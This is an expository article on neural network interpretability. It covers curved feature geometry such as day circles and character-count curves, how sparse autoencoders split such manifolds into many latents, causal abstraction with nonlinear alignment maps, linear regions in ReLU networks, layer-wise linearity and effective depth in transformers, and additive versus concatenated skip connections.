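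To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's dictionary directions by cosine similarity, because they expected an SAE to cover a circle with many latents that have similar directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed days, months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Few other groups were interpretable, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

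They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is":

| Model | Correct on weekdays | Correct on months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does little better than guessing. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that maps activations to points on the circle. At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation's position in the circle's plane to the point for a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The plane they had found with the SAE worked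 nearly as well as the fitted one.

These interventions show that later layers take the starting day from the circle, but not that they add days by rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't add by rotation. For "six months after August", the model adds in base 10, using the same neurons as for ordinary numbers, and only late layers convert the sum back to a position on the circle. The shape of a representation can therefore suggest a computation that the network doesn't perform.

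### Counting characters along a curve

In another case, the network does compute with the curve itself. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, the line width and whether the next word fits.

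Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe on an early layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the count does not lie along one direction. Cosine similarity is a poor guide to how far apart two counts are, because it is high for nearby counts, negative for more distant ones, and positive again for still more distant ones.

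One reason for the curve is that vectors on it can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish. Spacing 150 counts evenly along a single direction would require activations of very different lengths, and the normalization steps in a transformer would remove most of those differences.

The curve also makes comparison possible. An attention head, the part of a transformer layer that moves information between tokens, computes a vector for the current token and one for each earlier token. It copies most from the tokens whose vectors have the largest dot product with the current one. If count i and line width k were single numbers, the dot product would be their product, which has no peak where they match. Now suppose instead that they are points on a circle, at angles iθ and kθ. If the head rotates the count forward by εθ, the dot product is

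cos((k − i − ε)θ)

which is largest when the width exceeds the count by ε, just before the line is full.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the six-dimensional curves. In the residual stream, the cosine between a count vector and a width vector is at most about 0.25. After the weights of one such head act on them, the cosine is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. That head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together can. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

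Ablating the subspace that represents the character count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a break. Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the prediction by inserting "@@" into the prompt. They had noticed that some of the counting heads also respond to this string, which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting it drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

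The evidence that this model uses the curve is strong, though the swaps come from a single prompt. Later experiments on the same task, in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), suggest that reliance on the curve can vary. Ablating a three-dimensional helix fitted to the counts had little effect when lines were narrow but raised the line-breaking error as they became wider.

### What a dictionary does to a curve

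Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to rebuild every point of a circle centred on zero. Three are enough, but the sparsity penalty favours more. Suppose N directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The cheapest exact reconstruction of a point uses the two directions on either side of it, and the latents add up to at most 1/cos(π/N):

| Directions on the circle | Largest total of the latents | Average total |
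|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A real encoder only approximates these values, but the penalty still falls as more latents cover the circle, each active on a shorter arc. For the days of the week, seven latents with one active at a time have the lowest possible total, 1. Someone reading their labels would see seven separate features and no circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how an SAE divides its latents among features. In one regime of the model, curved features take up so many latents that the SAE learns far fewer features than it has latents.

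Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, measured this effect in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and examined concepts such as temperature, age, colour, days and years. An SAE can represent such a shape in three ways:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole shape.
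- Shattering: each latent covers its own patch, with little overlap.
- Dilution: several overlapping latents cover each patch.

For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. With capture, the explained variance would level off once the number of latents matched the number of dimensions the shape spans. Averaged over concepts and designs, it levelled off well beyond that point, which indicates dilution. They report that the total number of latents involved is often about ten times the number of dimensions, so a helix in three dimensions might take around 30. Because the result is an average, it doesn't show which of the five designs needs the fewest latents.

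Individual SAE latents can be misleading. In representations of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that were active every tenth year and others that followed the decade, but no single latent showed that the years form a helix. The dictionary directions matched poorly between SAEs, but the latents active on a given shape encoded positions along it in similar ways. Some of the disagreement between dictionaries may therefore come from different ways of dividing the same curve.

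Finding which latents belong together is difficult. Engels and colleagues had used cosine similarity between directions, but this method failed to recover the groups in a test with three latents for each of three concepts. Statistics of which latents are active together did recover them. Nine latents are too few to settle which method is better, but there is good reason for cosine similarity to fail, since latents on distant parts of a curve can have very different directions.

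The pieces can also be a useful starting point. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaking with probes and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They then found ten latents, in a dictionary of 10 million, that respond to overlapping ranges of the character count. These ten rebuilt the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. They call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" because the description is correct but more complicated than it needs to be.

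A more direct remedy is a dictionary whose entries are subspaces of several dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun built such dictionaries for vision models and called them Block-Sparse Featurizers. They report that most concepts in those models have more than one dimension.

### A circle still lies in a flat plane

These results contradict the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but they don't rule out linear representation. A circle lies in a plane within the activation space. The activation can still be a sum of contributions from different features, with the circle contributing a vector from its plane, and two linear probes can read the cosine and the sine. Engels and colleagues accept this point and call their features linear in that sense. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024. As *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and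 colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, linearity depends on whether features add and scale, not on how many dimensions each one has.

Linear decoders can pick out single days and some groups of days on the circle. The cosine between Wednesday's direction and each day's point is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Wednesday. A straight line can also separate the weekend from the other days, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because those three alternate with other days around the circle.

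A feature that no flat subspace isolates would be a stronger counterexample. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites one from small recurrent networks, which learned clearly nonlinear "onion" representations when trained to repeat sequences. It also notes that, at the time, nobody had found a variable in a pretrained large language model that affects the output and has a nonlinear representation. This may be partly because most searches allow only linear maps.

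### Why "any decoder" proves too much

Allowing every possible decoder would avoid this blind spot, but then the results would mean very little. Sutter and colleagues show this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher chooses an invertible function, the alignment map, that turns a layer's activation into new coordinates and assigns some of them to a variable in the algorithm. The test has four steps:

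1. Run the network on two inputs and apply the map to both activations.
2. Copy the variable's coordinates from the second activation into the first.
3. Convert the result back into an activation and run the remaining layers.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The share of matches is the interchange accuracy. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for practically every pairing of algorithm and network. They make five assumptions:

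- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the map as a lookup table. Since every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable v, and store v in one coordinate and the input's identity in the others. Swapping in a different value v′ gives a combination that no real input produces, so the map can convert it back into any unused activation from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The test succeeds even if the network never computes v, because the map computes it.

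A perfect map might exist but be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights and the task with Mary and John, where the algorithm's variable is the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and their accuracy over the course of the model's training roughly followed the model's own.

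Some restriction is needed for the test to mean anything, and Sutter and colleagues discuss three:

- Allow only linear maps. This rules out an arbitrary lookup table, but assumes the answer to the question of whether features are linear.
- Report accuracy together with the complexity of the map. A simple map that works is better evidence than a complex one, but there is no agreed rate of exchange between the two.
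- Test the map on new kinds of input. When the test sentences contained names that were absent from training, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had memorized names.

Testing on new inputs is the most informative check because it doesn't assume the feature has a particular shape. Running the same procedure on an untrained network is an additional control that takes little work.

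Requiring a map to be linear doesn't guarantee that it finds the real variable. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps also pass the test by linking causally unrelated features to imitate the variable. More flexible maps are more likely to do this. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Even when a map only imitates the variable, the real one may exist elsewhere in the activation in a nonlinear form.

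## What happens when nonlinear layers are chained

The difficulties so far arise within a single layer. Chaining layers adds another, because the nonlinear functions between them, such as ReLU, let a feature affect later layers differently on different inputs. Without these functions, a chain of any length would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

Suppose the first layer computes p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂, and the second computes p + 2q. Together they compute 3x₁ − x₂, which one layer could compute directly. Since W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, even a hundred weight matrices multiply into one, and the layers' constants also combine into one. Balogh (2026) points out in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* that a transformer's MLP would collapse in the same way without its nonlinear function. Because the chain in the example is linear, raising x₁ by 1 always raises the output by 3, whatever the value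 of x₂.

### Folding

Two ReLU units are enough to make a layer that behaves very differently when chained:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0. This function, the tent map, folds the interval in half and stretches the result to full length. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6, so no later layer can distinguish them.

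A second copy of T acts on the folded interval, so it does the same thing to both halves of the original. The graph now has four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number. Ten copies use 20 units and make 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to make that many, because each unit bends the graph at only one point.

After ten copies, an output of 0.6 can come from 1,024 different inputs spread over the whole interval. These inputs have no simple property in common. Changing the input by just 1/1,024 can also move the output from 0 to 1.

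### Counting the straight pieces

Any network of weighted sums and ReLUs has a graph made of flat pieces, because a chain of piecewise linear functions is itself piecewise linear, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, define a linear region as a largest possible connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function (here, a weighted sum plus a constant). They prove that with m inputs and L hidden layers of width d, where d is at least m, the best choice of weights gives at least

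⌊d/m⌋^(m(L − 1)) · [C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, m)]

regions. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from d.

For two inputs and four hidden layers of 8 units, this is 4⁶ × (1 + 8 + 28) = 4,096 × 37 = 151,552. The proof constructs such a network by folding. The first layer assigns four units to each input and folds each axis into four segments, so 16 squares overlap. The next two layers repeat this, making 16³ = 4,096 squares. The last layer cuts the folded square into 37 regions, and these cuts appear in each of the 4,096 squares.

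One hidden layer with the same 32 units can divide the plane into at most 529 regions. Each unit bends the function along a straight line. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines and so adds at most k regions, which limits the total to 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 529.

The deep network has only 249 weights and constants, so its 151,552 regions can't vary independently, and most are copies of a single pattern. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that this rigidity may help deep networks generalize.

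These are the largest numbers that well-chosen weights can produce, and typical networks are far below them. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) took a network that computes a sawtooth like the one above and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and constants, which removed most of the teeth. They also proved that in a network with random weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons, however the neurons are divided into layers. A neuron adds a bend only where its weighted sum crosses zero, and with ordinary random weights that sum rarely crosses zero many times.

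The proof applies to networks before training. To see what training does, Hanin and Rolnick trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits with 95 to 98% accuracy and counted the regions along lines through the input space. The count started at about one region per neuron and stayed within a small factor of that throughout training. So training on this task did not produce the folded solutions that the theory allows.

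Even so, a network with many inputs can have an enormous number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick's unproven estimate is the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. For 32 neurons and two inputs, that is about 1,000 regions instead of 151,552. For 784-pixel pictures, it is far more than anyone could list. But a network with many regions may still behave fairly simply. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites work on trained networks in which many neighbouring regions had similar linear functions.

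Counting the regions exactly is also usually impractical. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that this is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. It is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is hard. These are worst-case results, and programs can count the regions of small networks.

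The number of regions also depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature, and under these definitions a network with only six hidden units can have 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions. Some definitions count every distinct set of active units, while others merge neighbouring sets that give the same function.

### A direction has no fixed effect

Interpreting a network doesn't require a count of its regions, but it does require knowing how the network behaves in the relevant ones. For a single input this is easy to compute, because each ReLU then just multiplies its weighted sum by 1 or 0. These ones and zeros form a mask for each layer. With the masks as diagonal matrices D₁(x) and D₂(x), a network with two hidden layers has the Jacobian

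J(x) = W₃ · D₂(x) · W₂ · D₁(x) · W₁

The weight matrices are the same for every input, but the masks change, so a direction in one layer affects a direction in a later layer by different amounts in different regions.

The hand-made network that computes the distance between two inputs shows this with a single hidden layer, since x₁ has no single effect on its output. For the input (3, 1), the first and third units are active, so the mask is (1, 0, 1). Multiplying the output weights (1, 1, 0) by this mask leaves only the first unit, whose input weights are (1, −1), so raising x₁ raises the output. For the input (1, 2), the mask is (0, 1, 1). This leaves only the second unit, whose input weights are (−1, 1), so raising x₁ lowers the output.

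An effect can change sign even when no other part of the input changes. Let u be the strength of a feature in an early layer, and let a later layer compute

y = ReLU(u) − 2·ReLU(u − 1)

Raising u raises y as long as u is between 0 and 1, and lowers it once u is above 1:

| u | y | Change in y per unit of a small increase in u | Change in y if u is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
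| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

At u = 1.5, a small increase lowers y, but so does removing the feature. At u = 2, a small change in u still changes y, but removing the feature has no effect. Both results are correct because the tests measure different things, the effect of a small change and the effect of the feature's absence. Averaging over inputs can hide the relationship entirely. If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the average effect of a small change and the correlation between u and y are both zero, even though u completely determines y.

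The effect of one feature can also depend on another. For example, if a unit computes ReLU(u + v − 1), raising u from 0 to 1 raises the unit's value by 1 when v is 1, but changes nothing when v is 0. The unit therefore detects when two features are present together, such as "French" and "legal". A linear chain can't do this, because the effect of u never depends on v. The nonlinearity that makes the Jacobian vary also allows a network to combine features in this way.

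Many language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. With these functions, the masks change gradually rather than switching between 0 and 1, so there are no sharply bounded regions, but the Jacobian still varies with the input.

### Attention depends on the input too

An attention head decides how much to copy from each token by comparing activations. Its output for the current token is

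a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where each vⱼ is a linear function of one token's activation, and the weights a are positive and add up to 1. If there are two tokens and the first has a comparison score 2 higher than the second, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If its score is 2 lower, they are 0.12 and 0.88. The same small change to v₁ therefore has about seven times as much effect in the first case.

Changing a token's activation can change an attention head's attention weights, and with them the amount the head copies from every other token. Holding the attention weights fixed makes the head linear, which simplifies the analysis but leaves out what determines where the head copies from.

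The problem remains even when a plain dot product replaces the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) studies this simplified attention in networks that receive example data and a new case to predict. Every layer's output is a linear function of the data, but the coefficients themselves depend on the data, often in a complicated way.

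### How nonlinear are the steps in practice?

Trained transformers might be much simpler than this analysis allows. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024), by Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, gave early evidence for this by fitting a linear map from the activations at one layer to those at the next. The fit scored around 0.99, where 1 is a perfect prediction, in model families such as GPT, Llama and OPT.

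The residual stream explains much of this, because each layer usually adds a vector that is short compared with the stream. Even if that vector is one-tenth as long as the stream and no linear map can predict any of it, the score is still 1 − 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the earlier stream and scored only what each layer added, the scores were much lower. They also found a few tokens with unusually large nonlinear errors in some layers.

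A better test is to fit a linear map to a single component and put it in that component's place. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, did this for the MLPs of three small language models with 12 layers each. In GPT-2, a linear map explained 99.6% of the variance of one MLP's output and 22% of another's. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function but a very different pattern, so the amount of nonlinearity depends on training and not just on the design. Whipp measured the cost of each replacement in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be guessing among:

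| Model | Layer | Variance explained by a linear map | Added perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2nd | 95% | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 | 11th | 67% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 2nd | 45% | 63 |
| Pythia-160m | 11th | 86% | 12 |

A better linear fit doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. The map for Pythia's 11th layer left 14% of the variance unexplained, yet it led to a larger loss than the map for GPT-2's 11th layer, which left 33% unexplained. This comparison is rough because the models start from different perplexities. Coordinates with very large variance can also distort the overall share of variance explained. In GPT-2's 2nd layer, one output coordinate had about 100 times the median variance.

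Whipp also tried to explain the nonlinear remainder by adding products of a few input directions. In most layers, these products explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance, so the missing part isn't a simple interaction between two features.

Balogh ran similar replacements, one layer at a time, on larger models. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any single MLP raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first MLP raised perplexity by 513%. Small increases from single replacements don't imply that all the layers could be made linear together, because the errors may accumulate.

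Even within one layer, the need for nonlinearity depends on the context. Balogh trained a simple classifier to choose between the MLP and its linear replacement for each token. In GPT-2 models, the linear replacement could handle 25 to 56% of tokens with a performance loss of under 1%. These tokens could not be listed in advance, because a word's need for the full MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles had almost no correlation (0.04) with its need in other articles. An interpretation that treats an MLP as linear may therefore work for a word in one sentence and fail for the same word in another.

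### How much of the depth do models use?

If later layers barely respond to what earlier ones add, a long chain behaves more like a short one. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed them a lot, but skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Layers in the second half still mattered for predicting the current token but had little influence on predictions for future tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly refine the current prediction, largely independently of each other.

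They found no sign that the models used later layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. They also fitted linear maps between the layers of two separately trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion weights. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They located the layer where additions to the stream switch from cancelling what is already there to reinforcing it. On a test of everyday language understanding, this point was 58 to 69% of the way through the base models, with no clear trend by size. Neither training for long written reasoning nor harder problems moved it later. The percentage depends heavily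 on the measure. For the 32-billion-weight model on school mathematics, it was 73% by this measure, but 91 and 94% by two others based on when the prediction starts to resemble the final one.

Many layers in a deep network may do similar work, so that their errors partly cancel. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that the first and last layers of Pythia models turn the activation by a large angle, while the middle layers turn it by small, similar angles that shrink as models get deeper. In a formula they fitted to about 200 published training results, the part of the prediction error that depends on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Averaging over similar layers would produce this pattern, but so would other mechanisms. Liu and colleagues favour averaging because neighbouring layers' updates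 are only weakly related and because small artificial networks behaved similarly.

Similarity between layers doesn't by itself show that depth is unused. Suppose every layer adds a vector of the same length, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The sums after 30 and 31 layers still have a cosine similarity of √(30/31), or about 0.98, even though the last layer added an entirely new direction. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, make this point with a score that counts how many distinct states a model passes through. Perpendicular updates give a score of 2L/(L + 1) for L layers, which is always below 2. Fifteen of the 16 models they measured scored lower than this, mostly because the models' updates were correlated. Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading low scores as evidence of wasted layers. The skipping experiments are stronger evidence,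 because they test what the later layers respond to.

There is also some evidence that models use more depth when a task requires it. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short stories that link people by a chain of two to ten family relations, each with a one-token answer. They applied the model's final output step to earlier layers to see when the answer appeared. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. The smaller models showed little difference. The effect was clearer in models trained specifically on this task, especially when that training didn't preserve their general language ability.

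Curth and colleagues also replaced single activations with those from a story with one relation changed. When the chain of relations was longer, the models generally began combining information across tokens in earlier layers. So information can move at different layers for different inputs, and a description based on stories with short chains may give the wrong layers for stories with long ones.

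### Small steps can still matter

A chain of nearly linear steps can be clearly nonlinear as a whole. Suppose each of 30 layers computes x + 0.1·ReLU(x), so positive values grow by 10% per layer and negative ones stay the same. If the inputs follow a bell curve around zero, a linear map explains more than 99.9% of the variance of each step. Over the whole chain, positive inputs grow by a factor of 1.1³⁰, or about 17, so the best linear map from the first layer to the last explains only 78% of the variance.

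To measure what real layers compute only in combination, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, compared runs with different layers skipped. If layer i adds gᵢ(h) to the stream and layer j adds gⱼ(h), their joint part is

gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

The joint part of layers i and j is the change in layer j's output caused by layer i. For example, if h = 1, gᵢ(h) = ReLU(h) and gⱼ(h) = ReLU(h − 1), layer j adds 0 without layer i and 1 with it, so the joint part is 1. For larger groups of layers, Kim and Lim also subtract everything attributable to smaller groups.

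They measured groups of two to six adjacent layers in seven models with 0.4 to 7 billion weights, at the earliest version available and at the end of training. For pairs, the joint part grew from 0.30–0.43 to 0.52–0.80 times the length of the last layer's output. For groups of six, it grew from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40 times. So layers respond to combinations of earlier layers far more after training than before. These ratios aren't shares of the output, since the joint part can be longer than the output and point in a different direction.

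This can be true even if late layers are mostly independent. Kim and Lim map the interactions by depth in only one model, Pythia-410M, where the interactions are concentrated in the early layers, but not the first few. This is broadly consistent with what Csordás and colleagues found, that layers in the first half depend on each other more than layers in the second half do.

Removing the joint part also makes predictions worse. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, subtracting it from the activation raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. But a random vector is a weak baseline, because in thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions that later layers respond to. The result shows that the models depend on the joint part, but not that they depend on it more than on an equally long piece of a layer's ordinary output.

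## What adding and concatenating layer outputs changes

Both kinds of skip connection, addition and concatenation, shorten the chain between distant layers, but they preserve different information.

### What the next layer can recover

Suppose one layer produces x = (1, 0) and another produces y = (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1) and their concatenation is (1, 0, 0, 1). If the two layers swap outputs, the concatenation becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), but the sum is still (1, 1), so no later layer can distinguish the two cases from the sum. In general, adding any vector to x and subtracting it from y leaves the sum unchanged.

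The next layer usually starts with weighted sums. Let A be the weights it applies to x and B the weights it applies to y, so that its full weight matrix is W = [A B]. Then

W[x ; y] = Ax + By

The next layer therefore mixes the two parts, and its activation vector no longer keeps them separate. If A and B are equal, the result is A(x + y), the same as after addition, so addition is a special case of concatenation. For example, a unit with weights (2, −1) for x and (0, 3) for y gives 5 before the swap and −1 after it. With weights (2, −1) for both parts, it gives 1 each time.

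Adding layer outputs loses no information if the layers write to separate subspaces. If x always has the form (a, 0) and y the form (0, b), their sum (a, b) contains both. But the number of dimensions is limited. Each of the 32 layers in the 8-billion-weight Llama model adds two vectors to the token's initial vector, one from attention and one from the MLP. That makes 65 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, or 63 dimensions each if divided equally.

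Researchers can record x and y before the network adds them, so addition restricts what later layers can use more than it restricts what researchers can observe.

### Every earlier output at once

*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet, which divides an image network into blocks. Each layer receives the block's input and the outputs of all earlier layers in the block. The first layer has one source, the second has two, and so on, so a block of L layers has L(L + 1)/2 direct connections, compared with L in a plain chain.

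The input to each layer also becomes wider. A channel is one unit's map of values across the picture. If a block starts with k₀ channels and every layer adds k more, layer l receives k₀ + k(l − 1) channels. One 40-layer DenseNet has three blocks of 12 layers, starts with 16 channels and adds 12 per layer. The last layer of its first block receives 148 channels, and the classifier at the end receives 448. Each layer can add so few channels because it doesn't have to relearn or copy what earlier layers computed. On a large collection of photographs, a DenseNet with 20 million weights did about as well as a network with additive skip connections and more than 40 million weights.

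Because concatenation gives each earlier output its own weights, Huang and colleagues could see which earlier outputs each layer uses. They averaged the absolute weights between every pair of layers in a trained 40-layer network. Each layer's weights were spread over many earlier outputs in its block, including very early ones. In the second and third blocks, the weights on the block's input were the smallest, which suggests that many of that input's channels were redundant. The final classifier had larger weights on late outputs.

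The size of a weight is only a rough guide to its effect. Each DenseNet layer normalizes every channel, multiplies it by a learned scale, adds a learned constant, and then applies ReLU. *Exploiting Nontrivial Connectivity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Paraschiv, Borgholt and colleagues, 2017) points out that each layer can therefore scale the same features differently. Doubling a channel's scale and constant while halving the weights applied to it after the ReLU would change the map but not the network's output.

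A large weight also doesn't show that a network needs the source. In *Exploring Feature Reuse in DenseNet Architectures*, Hess (2018) trained versions of the 40-layer network in which each layer could use only its nearest few sources. With eight sources, the network reached 92.3% accuracy with less than half the weights of the full version, which reached 92.7%. Accuracy was 90.4% with four sources and 68.2% with one. These networks could learn different features from the original, so the results show that training can largely make up for missing distant connections, but the original network may still use them.

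U-Net is another common design that uses concatenation. It labels every pixel of a picture, for instance to outline cells under a microscope. Its first half shrinks the picture in stages, and its second half enlarges it again. Each stage of the second half also receives the output of the matching stage in the first half. Fine detail can therefore bypass the middle of the network, so a property missing from the middle layer may still affect the output.

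### The longer part dominates distances

Concatenation keeps x and y separate, but the longer vector can still dominate distances. Suppose x always has length 10 and y always has length 100. Their squared lengths are 100 and 10,000, so x contributes about 1% of the squared length of [x ; y]. Turning x by 90 degrees moves the joined vector by 14.1, but turning y by just over 8 degrees moves it equally far. The nearest neighbours of a joined vector will therefore mostly be inputs with a similar y, whatever their x.

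A difference in width has the same effect. If all 448 channels at the end of the DenseNet varied equally, the 12 channels from the last layer would account for 2.7% of the variance.

This also matters for sparse dictionaries, because their training minimizes a squared distance. A dictionary that ignored x could still account for 99% of the squared length of the joined vector. Crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries that cover several layers, have the same problem.

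Rescaling both parts to the same length removes the imbalance, but equal lengths don't mean equal importance to the network. If the next layer's weights for x (A) are 100 times as large as those for y (B), the shorter part, x, has the greater effect. Comparing Ax + By instead of [x ; y] accounts for these weights, but only for that layer.

### One running sum

A transformer's residual stream adds the layers' outputs to the token's initial vector, v₀:

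h = v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + …

Because the stream is a sum, each layer's output has a direct influence on later steps that we can calculate separately. If a later step multiplies the stream by weights w, the result is w·v₀ + w·v₁ + w·v₂ + …, with a separate number for each layer. For example, if the stream is (3, 1) + (1, −2) = (4, −1) and w = (1, 2), the two contributions are 5 and −3, and the total is 2. Transformers rescale the stream before using it, by an amount that depends on all the contributions, so this separation is exact only if we hold the scale fixed at its value for that input. The separation also leaves out indirect influences, since v₁ helps determine v₂ and every later output.

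Skip connections also keep layers in related coordinates. Without them, the next layer's weights can compensate for any reordering of a layer's units, so coordinate 5 in one layer has no particular relation to coordinate 5 in the next. With addition, any reordering has to apply to the whole stream. A direction written by the third layer stays the same at the tenth, unless other layers have cancelled it. This makes it reasonable to apply a model's final output step to earlier layers, as Curth and colleagues did. Concatenation leaves earlier numbers unchanged, so a probe trained on one DenseNet layer's output also works on the copy of that output in any later layer's input within the block.

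The running sum also tends to grow with depth. The sum of 64 perpendicular layer outputs of equal length is 8 times as long as each of them. Rescaling the sum to the length of one output shrinks each contribution to an eighth of its size. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this dilution as a defect of fixed sums.

### Millions of routes

A signal can pass through or skip each branch that adds its output to the stream. Two branches give four routes from input to output, and n branches give 2ⁿ. A 12-layer transformer has 24 branches, because each layer contains an attention step and an MLP, so it has about 16.8 million routes.

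If every branch multiplied its input by a constant, the routes would simply add up:

(1 + a₂)(1 + a₁)x = x + a₁x + a₂x + a₂a₁x

When a residual network has nonlinear branches, the results of following each route separately don't add up to the network's output. Suppose the first branch computes −2x, the second computes ReLU(x), and the input is x = 1. After the first branch, the value is 1 − 2 = −1. The second branch adds ReLU(−1) = 0, so the output is −1. Following each route separately gives 1 for skipping both branches, −2 for the first branch alone, ReLU(1) = 1 for the second alone, and ReLU(−2) = 0 for both, which add up to 0 instead of −1. We can't divide the second branch's output among the routes because the branch acts on the sum of everything that reaches it.

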